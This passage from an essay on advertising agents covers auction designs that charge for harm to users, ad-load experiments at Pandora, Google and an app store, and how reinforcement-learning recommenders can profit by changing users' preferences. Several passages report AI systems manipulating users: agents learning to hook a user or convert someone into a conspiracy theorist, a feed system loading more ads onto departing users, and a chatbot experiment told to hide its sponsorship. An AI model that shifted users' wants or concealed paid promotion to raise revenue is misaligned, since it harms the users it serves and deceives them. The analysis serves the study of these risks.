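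A hard limit bars an ad no matter how much the advertiser pays, and the agent applies the limit before calculating any scores. Stourm and Bax (2014), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, report that most display platforms rely on bans, for instance on violent images or animations that run too long. They object that if annoying ads work better, advertisers will make their ads as annoying as the rules allow. Platforms also have trouble enforcing rules about content they don't fully control.

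These objections are stronger for annoyance than for ruinous loans. Annoyance comes in degrees, which a score can reflect. With a grave harm, the operator mainly needs to be sure that the ad never appears, and a hard limit can ensure that however much the advertiser pays. The agent can also use both, applying the score to the ads that the limits allow.

### Who sets the exchange rate

In Engel and Chickering's design, the operator chooses λ, although it also receives the payment and so gains when λ is low. Users could instead choose λ in their account settings. But a user who pays nothing for a higher λ has good reason to pick the highest value available, so the setting would probably need to come with a subscription fee.

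A regulator could also require a minimum λ. This would achieve little if the operator still produced the estimates of harm, because halving all the estimates has the same effect on the ranking as halving λ. Anyone who checks λ therefore has to check the estimates as well.

If the effect on users is measured as the amount of money they would accept in exchange for it, λ = 1 gives a cent to the user the same weight as a cent to the operator. Someone who wants to maximise the total benefit in money would naturally choose this value. But it would protect rich people better, because they usually demand more for the same loss. A λ above 1 can also be justified, since the operator chose to run ads and the user only came to read the news.

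### Can one user's gain offset another's harm?

The loan's average effect of −9 cents could mean that every viewer loses 9 cents' worth of well-being, or that one in a thousand loses $90 and the others lose nothing. The score is the same in both cases, and it would also be the same if the operator offset that one borrower's loss by showing 9,000 other people an ad that benefits each of them by a cent.

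Utilitarians, who judge an action by the total well-being it produces, accept such trades if the gains outweigh the harms. Critics reply that nobody experiences the total, and that the borrower is just as deep in debt even if thousands of strangers have slightly better shoes. But a complete ban on such trades is also hard to defend, since even an ad for bicycles will lead a few people to have accidents.

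An operator can take a middle position by giving severe losses extra weight. If it multiplies losses above $50 by ten, the loan's effect becomes −90 cents in the version with one borrower, and any λ above about 0.06 excludes the loan. Enough small gains could still outweigh the borrower's loss. Only a hard limit prevents that, but it also keeps the ad from the occasional person whom a loan would save from eviction.

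### Auctions that charge for harm

Advertisers choose their own bids, so an operator can also make them pay for the harm their ads do. Zoë Abrams and Michael Schwarz proposed an auction that does this in *Ad Auction Design and User Experience* (2007). As Stourm and Bax describe it, the operator subtracts a charge for harm from each bid and gives the space to the ad with the highest adjusted bid. The winner pays the runner-up's adjusted bid plus the charge for its own ad.

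If the three payments are bids and λ = 1, the adjusted bids are −4 for the loan, 2.5 for the game and 3 for the shoes, so the shoe shop wins. Its charge is −1 cent because its ad benefits users by 1 cent, so it pays 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 cents. The lender's charge is 9 cents, so it would have to bid over 12 cents to beat the shoe shop's adjusted bid of 3. The winner's price does not depend on its own bid, so an advertiser gains nothing by bidding more or less than the space is worth to it.

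Stourm and Bax compare the charge to a Pigovian tax, a tax on an activity equal to the cost it imposes on others. The charge gives advertisers a reason to reduce the harm they cause. If the lender cut its fees and reduced the average harm from 9 cents to 3, it could win with a bid just over 6 cents. But the operator keeps the money, so if the lender bids 13 cents and wins, the operator collects 12 and the borrower is as badly off as before.

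The harm in this auction is also a loss to the platform rather than to the user. Stourm and Bax define it as the revenue the platform later loses because an annoyed user comes back less often, and they suggest measuring it with experiments like that of Goldstein and colleagues. An ad for a loan that ruins a borrower would carry no charge for harm if he kept browsing as much as before.

This definition explains why the auction can look attractive to a platform. In an example with ten randomly generated advertisers, the highest bidder offers 6.04, and its ad costs the platform 2.20 in later revenue. An ordinary auction charges the winner the second-highest bid, 5.57, so the platform keeps 3.37 after that loss. When the auction includes the charge, a more pleasant ad with a bid of 4.50 wins, and the platform keeps 3.84. The winning advertiser's profit also rises, from 0.47 to 0.75, but Stourm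 and Bax find that advertisers generally gain only if enough of them compete.

The three-ad example turns out differently because the harm there falls on the user. In an ordinary auction, the lender would win and pay 3 cents. With the charge, the operator gets 1.5 cents, so it loses half its revenue unless users reward it in some other way.

*Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types* (Bax, 2019) shows how to charge for the harm of seeing an ad when the advertiser pays only for clicks. Suppose the phone game bids 60 cents per click and one viewer in twenty clicks, so its bid is worth 3 cents per display. The operator subtracts the 0.5-cent harm of each display and enters the bid in the auction at 2.5 cents. If the game wins, the operator adds 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 cents to the price of each click, which recovers the charge on average. Bax also concludes that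 an ad should stay out of the auction if its expected harm exceeds the advertiser's offer. This is the same rule as the earlier one about scores below zero.

*The Pollution Effect* (2011) describes a similar "pollution tax" on irrelevant search ads, meant to compensate other advertisers when a bad ad leads people to stop looking at ads. The paper uses click rate as a proxy for an ad's usefulness to the user, and acknowledges that this can fail. The more people an ad for a harmful loan tempts to click, the more harm it would do and the lower its tax would be.

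### Software that can afford to overpay

These auctions rely on advertisers not paying more for a space than it is worth to them. But many advertisers now leave bidding to software, which often has a different goal. *Autobidding Auctions in the Presence of User Costs* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023) studies software that buys as much total value as it can, as long as total payments don't exceed that value. Such software can use its surplus from one space to overpay for another.

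Suppose an advertiser has no rivals for two ad spaces, and the operator charges it only for the harm its ads do. The ad in the first space is worth 11 cents to the advertiser and does 10 cents of harm, while the ad in the second is worth 0.1 cents and does 0.9 cents of harm. An advertiser that judged each purchase separately would buy only the first space, for a net benefit of 1 cent. The software buys both, because together they cost 10.9 cents and are worth 11.1 cents, and the net benefit falls to 0.2 cents. In the same way, a lender with a surplus elsewhere could pay 12 cents for the space in the three-ad example, even though the space is worth only 5 cents to it.

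Deng and colleagues construct worst cases in which almost none of the possible net benefit remains. Multiplying all the harm charges by the same number doesn't fix this, because a multiplier high enough to stop one advertiser from overpaying can drive out another whose ads do more good than harm. The researchers prove that suitable multipliers for each auction would preserve at least half of the best possible total, and that suitable multipliers for each advertiser would preserve at least a quarter.

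### What Google and Meta count as quality

Google and Meta already adjust their ad rankings for ad quality. Google describes the benefit to users as relevance. According to Pubcast (2025), a podcast for advertisers, Meta judges quality from user feedback and automated checks. It marks down ads that withhold information, use sensational language or bait people into clicking, and it also considers whether people leave immediately after clicking.

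These measures cover part of what matters to users, since clickbait wastes their time and misleading claims cause bad purchases. But they don't measure well-being. For example, a lender can state its interest rate in plain words on a page that works well, and the people who click may go on to apply. Such an ad would probably get a good quality score, and its high rate of applications would push it further up the ranking, whether or not the borrowers can repay.

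### Two designs for chatbots

Researchers have begun to design auctions for ads in text that a language model writes, and they disagree about whose benefit to maximise. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines social welfare as the benefit to advertisers and the platform, leaving out the user. Payments between them cancel out, so welfare equals the value of the ads to the advertisers.

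In this design, the chatbot first writes its answer without ads. Advertisers have already bid on broad categories such as hotels or electronics, and another language model rates how well each category fits each gap in the text. The auction multiplies each bid by its rating. In one example, an electronics shop bids 20, but its ad fits so poorly into advice about a trip that its bid counts for only 5. A travel company whose ad fits perfectly can win with any bid above 5, and pays 5.

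Ads that fit the surrounding text are less disruptive, which benefits users somewhat, but an ad for a ruinous loan also fits well below a paragraph about debt. The auction inserts a fixed number of ads in each answer, so it can't show none when all the candidates are bad. Any protection for users has to come from outside the auction, where the platform can screen ads for deception and label each one because advertisers submit them finished and in advance. Xu and colleagues leave it to future research to align the platform's goals with users' trust and preferences, although 31 of the 48 people they surveyed called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable.

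In *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a food-court chatbot that recommends a burger restaurant or a Thai restaurant. The platform chooses how strongly to promote each one, on a scale from 0 to 4, and looks for the combination with the highest total value to both restaurants and the user. Stronger promotion can lower this total because sales talk irritates the user.

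The user's part of the total is worth up to 70 points, a weight Liu and colleagues call "a key hyperparameter for the platform to adjust". It plays the same role as λ, and the operator sets it. Another language model awards the points for how informative, entertaining and readable the answer is. No real diners took part, so the study didn't measure whether people were glad of the advice after eating.

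The designs also differ in what they disclose. The one that leaves the user out labels every ad. The design by Liu and colleagues counts the user's satisfaction, but their experiment hid the sponsorship. The prompt told the chatbot how much effort to make for each restaurant and instructed it not to reveal this.

### When the best-looking ad is only lucky

All these rules use estimates, and choosing the highest score tends to select ads whose estimates are too high, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Suppose 100 ads pay the same and none affects users, but each estimate of that effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cent. The agent picks the ad with the highest estimate, which is about +2.5 cents on average, although the true effect is zero.

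The error grows with the number of candidates. The best-looking of 10 such ads appears to raise well-being by about 1.5 cents, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. The error can also hide real harm. If all 100 ads lowered users' well-being by 2 cents, the best-looking one would still appear to raise it by half a cent.

A higher λ makes such mistakes more expensive because it multiplies the errors along with the effects. At λ = 1, the agent would choose the lucky ad over an equally harmless one that pays 2 cents more. At λ = 5, it would give up as much as 12 cents with no benefit to the user. So if an operator's estimates are poor, a high λ can lose it a lot of money without helping its users.

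One remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average for similar ads, as the previous section did for loan ads. If all the ads have the same true effect, each ad's own estimate gets a weight of zero, and the lucky ad loses its entire advantage. If true effects instead vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 cents, and the error is still 1 cent, the weight is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. The best-looking of 100 ads then has an estimate of about +2.8 cents, which shrinks to +0.56 cents. Ads picked this way have that same true effect on average, so the correction removes the bias from choosing the highest estimate.

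Shrinking matters even more when the operator has tested some ads less than others. Suppose 50 of the ads are new, with an error of 2 cents, and the other 50 are well tested, with an error of 0.1 cents. The best-looking new ad has an estimate of about +4.6 cents, and the best-looking tested ad about +1.1. Without shrinking, the agent would choose the new ad, mainly because the operator knows so little about it. After shrinking, the new ad's estimate falls to about +0.3 while the tested ad's stays at about +1.1, so the agent chooses the tested ad.

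Liu and colleagues use a form of this remedy in one of their methods, which combines the scores of similar levels of promotion and chooses the combination with the best corrected estimate instead of the best observed score. With enough data, this method reached an average total of 190.7, compared with 187.0 for a standard method that did not share information in this way. The researchers judged each choice by the average score of 50 complete answers, drawn from a stock generated in advance. An operator can check a winning ad by testing it again on new people, because the luck that made it win does not carry over to the new test.

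Hard limits are subject to the same errors if they depend on estimates for single ads. Suppose the operator bars every ad with an estimated effect below −5 cents, and the estimates have an error of 3 cents. Of 100 loan ads that each have a true effect of −9 cents, about nine would pass. The one with the highest estimate would appear to have an effect of only −1.5 cents, and at λ = 0.5 its score of 4.2 would be higher than the phone game's. If loan ads typically differ from their average of −9 cents by about 1 cent, shrinking the estimate toward that average changes it from −1.5 to −8.25 cents, and the ad is barred. The operator could also bar the whole category, but that would exclude any lender whose loans really are better.

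Shrinking estimates toward the category average corrects only random errors. If loans with low initial payments look harmless for the first six months, the category average is also too favourable, and shrinking moves every estimate toward that wrong average.

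## How many advertisements to show, and what users do over time

So far the agent has chosen an ad for a single space, but the operator also decides how many spaces there are. The number of ads shown per page, search, hour or conversation is called the ad load. A common argument holds that operators don't need to weigh users' well-being separately when setting it, because long-run profit already protects users. Annoyed users leave or stop looking at ads, so an operator that shows too many loses money.

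Suppose a music service plays 20% more ads per hour, and people respond by listening 6% less. The service then plays 1.20 × 0.94 = 1.128 times as many ads, so revenue rises 12.8% if the price per ad stays the same. If people listen 18% less, it plays 1.20 × 0.82 = 0.984 times as many ads, and revenue falls 1.6%. Revenue breaks even when listening hours fall by 16.7%.

An operator that stopped measuring after a month, when the loss was still 6%, would add the ads even if the loss later reached 18%. The argument therefore holds only if users eventually respond strongly and the operator measures for long enough to see it.

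### Learning to ignore ads

Users can keep using a service but pay less attention to its ads. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) call this "ads blindness" and call the opposite, a growing willingness to click on ads, "ads sightedness". They studied both on Google's search pages, where the company loses revenue when a user stays but stops clicking on ads.

This learning is hard to measure because a change in the ads affects clicks in two ways. If Google adds a third ad above the results, the share of ads that people click may fall the same day because the third ad is less relevant than the first. Over the following months, the share may fall further as people learn that the ads aren't worth reading. The immediate effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the system, so it can easily hide the learning.

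Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways to separate the immediate effect of new ads from what users learn over time. One is to show the new ads to one group for a few months, keep another group on the old ads, and then show both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicks after the switch must come from what people learned before it. But the operator gets no result until the experiment is over.

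The other method gives a result every day. Google keeps one group on the new ads throughout. Each day it also draws a fresh random group from a large pool of users who normally see the old ads, and shows them the new ones for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, but only one has months of experience with them. If the experienced group clicks on 2.7% of ads on day 90 and the fresh group on 3%, learning has reduced clicks by 10%.

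Hohnhold and his co-authors tracked ten changes to ad load and ranking in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, and roughly the same speed of learning fitted all ten. If half of the remaining change happens every h days, the change after t days is

final change × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

If h is 60 days (an invented figure) and clicks per ad eventually fall by 18%, they will have fallen by only 2.7% after two weeks. An operator that had added 20% more ads would see revenue up 16.8% at that point, but eventually down 1.6%.

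Whether users learned to click ads more or less often depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the advertiser's page. Google used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements, and in 2011 it changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the ad load on mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, report that this was good for both users and the business.

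This is the best evidence for the argument that the profit motive protects users, since a company with excellent data found that it had been showing more ads than was good for its own business. But the profit motive protected only people's willingness to click. At least until borrowers have to start repaying, a payday lender with a relevant ad and a clear page doesn't reduce that willingness.

### Twenty-one months on Pandora

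Pandora, an American internet radio service, plays audio ads between songs. From June 2014 to April 2016, it ran an experiment on nine groups of about 1.8 million listeners each, and kept everyone in the same group throughout. Each group had a different combination of breaks per hour (three, four or six) and average ads per break (1, 1.5 or 2). Because Pandora couldn't sell every slot and changed only its mobile app, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads per hour.

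Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.08% in the final month of the experiment. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have missed about two thirds of it. In a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening also took more than a year to settle.

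Most of the lost hours came from people who listened on fewer days (42%) or had stopped altogether (40%). Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora, so an operator that watched only session length would have missed most of the loss.

Pandora could not have learned this from its ordinary records. When Goli and colleagues looked at listeners whose ad load had not been deliberately changed, extra ads seemed to reduce listening hours about three times as much as they really did. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad, so people who listen all day use up the ads available for them. Their ad load falls because they listen so much, but it looks as if they listen more because their ad load is low.

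The slow response supports half of the argument, since short tests do understate how much listening the operator loses by showing more ads. But even the full response is small. With 20% more ads, listening would fall by about 0.4% in the short run and 1.4% in the long run. At a constant price per ad, revenue would rise 19.5% by the short-run estimate and 18.3% by the long-run estimate. Waiting a year and a half therefore lowers the estimated revenue gain by just over one percentage point, and the operator still gains by adding the ads.

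If the straight line that fits Pandora's data continued far beyond the ad loads the company tested, ad revenue would peak at about 26 ads per hour, seven times the usual number. The line probably doesn't continue that far, and advertisers would pay less for the twentieth ad in an hour. Pandora filled only about 3.6 of the 5.3 slots per hour that its usual schedule provided, so a shortage of advertisers may have protected listeners more than Pandora's fear of losing them did. Goli and colleagues' agreement with the company did not allow them to publish a full comparison of costs and benefits.

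More ads also led some listeners to pay for Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. For every 10,000 listeners, each additional ad per hour led about 14 more to subscribe and 34 more to stop listening altogether. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to leave.

An operator that knows this and wants long-run profit has a reason to show more ads to the people most likely to pay to escape them, even if this annoys those users. Goli and colleagues concluded from the later Pandora experiment that reallocating ads this way could increase subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, though it might make listeners worse off.

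### One to six ads in an app store

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, studied an Android app store in an Asian country. For 66 days from September 2023, the store randomly assigned just over five million users to see one, two, three, four, five or six ads above the ordinary results of each search. Advertisers paid when someone installed their app.

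| | One ad | Three ads | Six ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user (scaled) | 35.72 | 44.54 | 51.18 |
| Installs per user | 3.19 | 3.13 | 3.03 |
| Users who search on a given day | 4.95% | 4.89% | 4.84% |
| Searches per user | 5.14 | 5.30 | 5.31 |

Going from one ad to six raised revenue by 43% and lowered installs by 5%. The share of users who searched on a given day fell by 2.2%, but searches per user rose by 3.3%. Sahni and Zhang had taken extra searches on a search engine as a sign that people liked what they found. In the app store, the extra searches came with fewer installs, and Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think people probably searched again because they hadn't found the app they wanted.

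In the groups with four or more ads, engagement was still declining slowly relative to the one-ad group during the experiment. If this store's users take as long to adjust as Pandora's listeners did, the 66-day experiment would capture only part of the loss. But the operator would still have a financial reason to show six ads rather than one unless revenue per user in the six-ad group, which already reflects the visits lost during the experiment, fell by a further 30%.

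On some queries the store gains nothing from extra ads, which the average doesn't show. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided the 10,000 queries with the most installs from ads into thirds, according to how often a single ad led to an install. In the lowest third, going from one ad to six reduced installs per search by about 6% and didn't raise revenue. In the highest third, it reduced installs by about 7% and raised revenue by 52%. Profit therefore gives the store a reason to show fewer ads in the lowest third, but to show all six in the highest, where users lose about as much.

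### An algorithm that sets the number for each search

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan then designed an algorithm that chooses the number of ads separately for each query, and the store used it for most of its users. When someone searches, the algorithm takes all searches for the same words over the past three days and sorts them by how many ads they showed. For each number from one to six, it calculates the average revenue and the average number of installs per search. It then computes

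score = 0.01 × average revenue + average installs − 0.001 × number of ads,

and shows the number of ads with the highest score. The last term only breaks near-ties in favour of fewer ads. If the query had fewer than 100 searches in the three days, the averages are too unreliable, and the algorithm shows four ads.

If the algorithm chose the number of ads for every user, then once it settled on two for a query, it would get no new data on what happens with six. The store therefore kept 10% of users in fixed groups: 5% always saw one ad, and five groups of 1% always saw two, three, four, five and six ads respectively. These groups provide new data on every ad load and show how users respond to the same load over several weeks, including whether they search less often.

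Rashid and Yoganarasimhan illustrate the calculation with a query for a brand that advertises its own app one day but not the next.

| Period | Ads | Installs per search | Revenue per search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand advertises | 2 | 0.50 | 36 | 0.858 |
| | 4 | 0.38 | 60 | 0.976 |
| | 6 | 0.27 | 84 | **1.104** |
| Brand has stopped | 2 | 0.48 | 32 | **0.798** |
| | 4 | 0.33 | 40 | 0.726 |
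| | 6 | 0.18 | 36 | 0.534 |

While the brand advertises, the algorithm shows six ads, even though installs per search drop from 0.50 to 0.27, because the additional revenue outweighs the drop. After the brand stops, six ads earn much less, and the algorithm switches to two.

That choice depends on the weight of 0.01, which makes one install worth 100 units of revenue. The weight multiplies revenue, so it works in the opposite direction from the exchange rate λ. If the weight were 0.004, an install would be worth 250 units, and the algorithm would show two ads in both periods.

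Rashid and Yoganarasimhan took the weight from the first experiment, not from what an install is worth to a user. In that experiment, going from one ad to six raised revenue by 15.455 units and reduced installs by 0.165 per user, a ratio of about 0.01. This makes revenue and installs comparable, but it values users' installs according to the store's existing trade-off. The researchers say explicitly that the weight isn't a claim about long-run welfare.

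For 22 days in December 2023, the algorithm chose how many ads to show 20.1 million users, averaging 3.1 per search. Compared with always showing one ad, as the store had done before the experiments, it raised revenue by 36.8% and lowered installs by 1.1%. Always showing five ads earned almost exactly the same revenue per user as the algorithm, but led to 3% fewer installs. The algorithm therefore served users better than always showing five ads, and slightly worse than showing one.

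Daily engagement did not differ detectably between the algorithm's users and the one-ad group, but 22 days is short compared with the year that Pandora's listeners took to react. The score leaves out such slow effects. If six ads make someone give up on the store next spring, the three-day averages won't change, because they include only people who are still searching. The fixed groups could reveal the loss, but a person would have to notice it and adjust the weight. Rashid was a paid intern at the company during the experiments, though the researchers report that the company had no say over what they published.

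### Putting future visits into the score

An operator can count each ad's effect on what the user will do later. *User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this, motivated by Google's findings about ads blindness. In the model, each user has a state, their current willingness to click, and the ads shown in one round change that state for the next. The operator maximises total future revenue, with later revenue counting for less.

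Suppose a user clicks on 10% of ads. A misleading ad pays 30 cents per click and halves her willingness to click each time she sees it. An honest ad pays 20 cents and leaves it unchanged. In the first round the misleading ad earns an average of 3 cents and the honest one 2. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the totals are

honest: 2 / (1 − γ), misleading: 3 / (1 − γ/2).

At γ = 0.9 the honest ad is worth 20 cents in total and the misleading one about 5.5. The two tie at γ = 0.5, and below that the misleading ad earns more. A patient operator would therefore choose the honest ad even if it didn't care about the user.

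Cai and colleagues prove which auction is best in this setting. In the standard result for a single round, the space goes to the advertiser with the highest "virtual value", which is its value for the space, reduced to account for what the operator can't expect to collect. If advertisers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 cents, an advertiser with value v has a virtual value of 2v − 100. One that values the space at 45 cents therefore has a virtual value of −10, and its ad doesn't appear even if no one else wants the space. Cai and colleagues add a correction for the ad's effect on future revenue. If the ad is good enough to make the user more willing to click later, and this is worth 15 cents, the advertiser's total rises to 5 and its ad can appear.

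Like Stourm and Bax's charge for harm, the correction measures future revenue, not well-being, so it is positive for an ad that brings a gambler back to click on more casino ads.

The discount γ can also stand for the chance that the user comes back. If that chance is only 40%, the misleading ad is more profitable even for a patient operator. Something similar happened at ShareChat, an Indian social media company with 180 million monthly users.

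*Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (Sagtani, Jhawar and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat's engineers trained a system to choose the number and position of ads in each part of a user's feed. They used records of ads that the company had placed at random. "Off-policy" means that the system learns how well one rule would work from records made under another. If the random rule used each of ten layouts 10% of the time, the engineers can find the records where it used the layout the new rule would have chosen, and count each one ten times. The version they tested also used a model's predictions and applied this weighting only to the prediction errors, which makes the estimates less erratic.

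The system maximised β × satisfaction + (1 − β) × advertising. The satisfaction score combined signals such as likes, videos played and leaving right after an ad, weighted so that the score best tracked whether the user came back the next day. A two-week test compared the system with a simpler rule that adjusted ad load to how active each user was. With β = 0.8, revenue rose by 1.45% and time spent by 0.14%, while the change in next-day return was too small to distinguish from chance. With β = 0.9, next-day return rose by 0.08% and revenue by 0.2%. ShareChat later used the system for all its users.

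The engineers then looked at what the β = 0.8 version had learned. It mostly showed fewer ads as users became less active, but it showed more ads to the least active users. These users were likely to leave whatever it did, so showing them fewer ads would hardly have raised their satisfaction score, while showing them more brought in revenue before they left. Sagtani and colleagues report this as an interesting detail. It is also a counterexample to the idea that pursuing long-run profit protects users, because the users closest to giving up are worth the least future revenue, which leaves the system little reason to limit their ads.

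### Losses that don't drive users away

Even users who stay can lose much of a service's benefit when it shows more ads. Suppose an hour of music is worth 50 cents to a listener and each ad bothers her as much as losing 5 cents would. She gains 30 cents an hour with four ads and 10 cents with eight. She keeps listening because she still gains something, even though she has lost two thirds of her benefit. The operator loses money only when the extra ads make someone stop listening, but its choice of ad load also affects everyone who stays.

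In Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's study of an app store, showing six times as many ads reduced daily engagement by only 2.2%. This may be partly because the store has over 70% of its market, so users who dislike the ads may have nowhere convenient to go. The small drop therefore doesn't show whether users hardly mind the ads or mind them but have no other choice.

Users also have to connect the harm with its cause. Pandora's listeners could hear every ad, and their response still took more than a year to develop fully. Someone who borrows through an advertised app may get into trouble six months later, and will probably blame the lender or himself. The mechanism Google measured works best when disappointment follows within seconds of a click.

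Goli and colleagues suggest that Pandora's listeners responded slowly to more ads partly out of habit. Someone who has put on the same station every morning for years doesn't reconsider it each time the ads increase. The operator collects the extra revenue in the meantime, and an agent that strengthens such habits can raise the ad load further before users leave.

These studies also measure users' interests by proxy. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan use installs because they show within moments whether a search led to an app that someone wanted. But finance apps are among the most advertised in the store, and an install of a predatory loan app counts as much as one of a good dictionary. Return visits have a similar weakness, and a drop in use isn't always a bad sign. In the Facebook experiment, people who saw ads spent less time on the service but didn't value it measurably less.

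The app store could get a better measure by asking users in its fixed groups, some months later, which installs they regretted. If users often regretted installing certain kinds of app, the algorithm could give those installs less weight or count them as losses.

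## When the agent earns more by changing the user

An operator can raise its revenue by choosing better-paying ads or by showing more of them. An agent that plans over many sessions can also raise revenue by changing what the user wants. A change in wants caused by the agent's own choices is called a preference shift. Some changes in users reduce revenue, such as learning to ignore ads, but others increase it.

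### Ten sessions with one user

Suppose an agent shows a user one ad in each of ten sessions. Ad Y, for a bookshop, pays 2 cents and doesn't change her. Ad X, for a game with daily rewards, pays 1 cent but gets her hooked. From the next session on, she clicks on so many offers of extra lives that every session pays 4 cents.

An agent that considers only the next session always shows Y, because Y earns 2 cents and X earns 1, and it makes 20 cents in total. An agent that maximizes its total over all ten sessions shows X first and earns 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 cents. Each session of delay would lower that total by 2 cents. Even showing X for the first time in the ninth session would raise the total from 20 cents to 21.

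The user's well-being is worth +1 cent per session while she is calm and −3 while she is hooked, starting with the session after X. Ten calm sessions add up to +10. One calm session and nine hooked ones add up to −26. With an exchange rate of λ = 0.5, the totals are:

| | Payment | Well-being | Score | Score if she reports +1 while hooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y every time | 20 | +10 | 25 | 25 |
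| X first | 37 | −26 | 24 | 42 |

The agent now shows Y, but by a narrow margin. A hooked session scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, the same as a calm one, so X scores lower overall only because the session in which it appears pays 1 cent less. If the operator set λ at 0.45, X would score higher than Y over any run of seven or more sessions. If the operator kept λ at 0.5 but estimated a hooked session at −2.7 instead of −3, X would score 25.35 and Y 25.

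The last column is more worrying. The operator has to estimate her well-being somehow, and if it surveys her, she may say that she loves the game, because the same ad that raised the payments also changed her answer. X then wins by 42 to 25.

### How the incentive arises

An agent can learn to make users addicted even if nobody at the company wants that. Operators can train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different actions and gradually favors those followed by more reward. The records show that sessions after X earn 4 cents, but not whether the user found a hobby or developed a compulsion. The agent gets the same reward in both cases.

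*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this mathematically. The usual reinforcement learning model has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single fixed reward function. The paper adds a variable for the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function.

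In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment comes out ahead from the third step on, so it converts him if it plans that far ahead.

They prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible sets of wants, nothing is random and a change can't be undone. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could otherwise, then over a long enough period every optimal policy changes the person. Payments in the ten-session example meet this condition, because a hooked session pays 4 cents and a calm one pays 2. With the true well-being effects included at λ = 0.5, both kinds of session average 2.5, so the condition no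 longer holds. The proof covers only optimal policies and doesn't show how often a real agent would find one, or whether real people change in the way it assumes.

### Tastes before or after persuasion

The operator therefore has to decide whether to count the +1 the user gives once hooked or the −3 she would have given beforehand. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

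Recommenders trained on engagement in effect judge each moment by what the user wants at that moment, which favors changing what she wants. Judging every moment by her final wants is even more permissive of such changes, because it ignores her earlier objections. Under this second objective, the system scores higher by changing her wants even if it looks only one step ahead.

Judging by her initial wants would rule out X, but it can trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wants, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to drift away. Initial wants can even be a reason to change someone. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate living as one. An assistant that follows his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

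The designer could instead judge the system by the wants the person would have developed without it. This avoids the trap, but it gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better wants than those. The designer could also pick one set of wants as the correct one, but then someone has to decide what a stranger ought to want. The most cautious proposal allows only behavior that every version of the person would prefer to having no system, which in Bob's case means leaving him alone.

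Carroll and colleagues consider such caution a drawback, because a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful only if it influences people. The drawback is smaller for an advertising agent, because the user didn't come to have her tastes improved and loses little if an ad space stays empty.

In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh study the same choice between earlier and later tastes, and add the seller's response. They call welfare ex-ante when it is judged by the earlier tastes and ex-post when it is judged by the later ones. Ads in their model carry no information and only make people willing to pay more.

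Suppose the most that shoppers would pay for a pair of shoes is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the shoes cost nothing to make. Without ads, the seller charges $50 and half the shoppers buy. If ads raise the amount everyone would pay by the same amount, the seller's best price is about $57. If ads can raise it by a different amount for each shopper, the best price is about $82, because they can persuade people who would have paid slightly less than that to pay the full price. Shoppers who would have bought anyway pay more, and others buy shoes they didn't think were worth the money.

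The same precision could help shoppers if someone used it on their behalf. The plan that is best for them on the ex-ante measure brings the price down to about $27. At $50 the seller earns $25 per shopper, so it will cut the price to $27 only if at least 93% of shoppers then buy. The ads therefore have to persuade everyone who valued the shoes at between about $7 and $27 that they are worth $27. A woman who valued them at $60 now gains $33 instead of $10. A man who valued them at $10 before the ads now buys them for $27, so he loses $17 judged by his earlier tastes, though he breaks even judged by his new ones.

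On the ex-post measure, advertising to people who would have bought anyway can also be worthwhile, because making them want the shoes more counts as a benefit. An operator that used this measure would reward its agent for creating desire, as it would if it trusted the hooked user's survey. The ex-ante measure is safer for an agent paid to persuade, though it would also count against an ad that gave someone a lasting love of opera.

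### What the platform knows and the user doesn't

An agent can also profit from a user whose wants stay the same, if it knows how she will misjudge a product. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. Each product is either good or bad, and she learns which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive design or a delayed cost hides their faults for a while. Once the gloss fades, the faults start to show.

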